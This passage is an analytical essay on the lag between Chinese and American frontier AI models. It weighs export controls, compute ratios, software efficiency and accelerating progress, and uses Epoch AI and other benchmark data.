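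In Epoch AI's essay, Ho tentatively guesses that the overall gap in compute hasn't changed much over time, and that this is why the gap in capability hasn't either. If so, the export controls did not widen the gap in compute, although China might have narrowed it without them.

The measurements are also too crude to detect a moderate effect. If the controls had doubled R from 3.5 to 7, the formula would predict an extra 2.6 to 4.1 months of lag, but published estimates of the lag for a single model differ by more than that.

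Other things changed around the time of the export controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT eight weeks after the first controls, and investors in both countries changed their plans. The US government restricted China's access to chips because China was already the strongest competitor, so China is not a typical case. There is also no similar country without controls to show what would have happened otherwise.

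The next few months won't provide clearer evidence, because the government restricted foreign rentals in the same autumn that American developers strengthened their defences against distillation. If the Chinese lag grows in 2027, both changes will be plausible causes.

### Whether compute sets the gap or skill has offset it

The size of the gap supports the case for compute. With the middle estimate of software progress, the formula predicts a gap of 7 months, the same as Epoch AI's average. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has also come from the United States, which has the most chips. Ho doubts that efficiency can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, and expects the gap to stay about the same or widen over the next two or three years.

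Some people in China agree. Ho quotes Tang Jie of Zhipu as saying that American AI may be pulling further ahead. Tang said this before K3 came out, but he has run a leading Chinese developer and knows how good its unreleased models are. His company needs chips and money, so he also has a reason to stress the shortage.

The case for skill starts from the lower estimate of software progress, which implies that China should be 12 months behind. China has nearly always been closer than that. 佘 says Moonshot's K3 cut the gap from more than a year to about four months, and K3.1 Pro is closer still. At launch, K3.1 Pro scored two points higher than Google's Gemini 4 Argon on Artificial Analysis's main index, even though Google owned more than twice as much compute as all of China at the end of 2025. Amazon also has far more compute than Moonshot, but the open-weight model it released in December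 was 175 days behind the frontier.

The examples of Google and Amazon don't rule out compute as the explanation. Both companies use much of their compute for other things, and the best of several companies sets the American frontier, so one of them can fall behind without lowering it. The evidence that Moonshot's success comes from skill is also mixed. Maier reports that K3.1 Pro differs from K3 mainly in its post-training, for which Moonshot says it used substantially more compute. scaling01 thinks K3 is larger than some of the American models it beat and less efficient at reasoning, though American companies don't publish the sizes of their models.

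Adding one term to the formula shows why the dispute is so hard to settle. Let s be the factor by which the follower gets more out of its compute than the leader does. The lag becomes

t = ln(R / s) / ln G

and s follows from the measured lag:

| Measured lag | s if G = 7.5 | s if G = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 7 months | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 months | 1.8 | 0.8 |

At the average lag of seven months, compute explains the whole gap if G is 25, because Chinese developers then get about as much from each chip as American ones do, but if G is 7.5 they get more than twice as much. Nobody knows the rate of software progress well enough to choose between these values, so the seven-month lag is consistent with both conclusions. The lag would have to be as short as three months to imply a substantial Chinese advantage per chip at both values of G.

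Even a high s wouldn't prove that Chinese researchers are more skilled, because s would include everything the formula leaves out: distillation, published American methods, chips rented abroad, training aimed at popular benchmarks, and the compute that Chinese developers save by having fewer customers. The one independent sign of real efficiency is CAISI's finding that V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. But the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, and prices depend on profit margins as well as engineering.

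Trends in the lag might eventually settle the question, but for now they depend on which index is used. In July 2026, scaling01 extended the trend lines and projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never on Epoch AI's. UK AISI found that open models lagged by 4 to 7 months on hacking in its latest test, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Raschka's figures for Chinese models' lag at release have fallen from 130 days for R1 to 95 for K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro. However, three models are too few to establish a trend, and R1 was a response to the first reasoning models, which gave American developers an unusually large jump.

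### When progress speeds up

The same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason (Epoch AI). A seven-month lag equals about 8 points at the faster rate and 3.5 at the slower one. In Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, a four-month lag in 2026 has meant a difference of 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

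If the longest task a model can handle doubles every four months, a developer six months ahead has AI that can do tasks 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long as its rival's can. If the doubling time falls to two months, the same lead means tasks 8 times as long.

By the formula, faster progress should shorten the lag. If it doesn't, the ratio of effective compute must have grown. This could easily happen if AI begins to speed up AI research, because the leader gets the help first. Suppose the leader's methods start to improve 100-fold a year instead of tenfold, and the follower's do the same seven months later. In those seven months the leader's advantage grows from 7-fold to

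7 × 10^(7/12) ≈ 27-fold.

Once both countries are progressing at the new rate, the lag is still about seven months, so tracking only the lag would not reveal the change in rate.

Forecasts of how long China will take to match a particular American model therefore give longer lags than backward-looking estimates do. Using Epoch AI's index, scaling01 forecast that the best Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The trends for Moonshot and Zhipu alone implied a lag of somewhat less than nine months.

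### What two countries can show

Even if the formula matched the lag perfectly, a single pair of countries would be weak evidence that compute explains it. The United States also has more capital, higher salaries and more paying customers than China, and each of those differences would fit a seven-month lag as well as the difference in chips does. Measuring the lag every month makes the estimate more precise, but the comparison still covers only two countries.

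A general law would also have to fit countries with much less compute, but there are hardly any to test it on. France is the best candidate. The Paris company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3 in May 2025. The model scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, a level that American models had reached some eight to eleven months earlier. France has far less compute than China, so the formula would predict a much longer lag. But Mistral's score is uncertain enough that the model might have been more than two years behind, and some of the company's staff had learned their methods at Meta and Google DeepMind.

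It can also be hard to assign a model to one country. Epoch AI states that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States, and it counts Gemini 3 Pro, which led its index in late 2025, among them. But Epoch AI's data lists the country of the model's developer, Google DeepMind, as both the United States and the United Kingdom.
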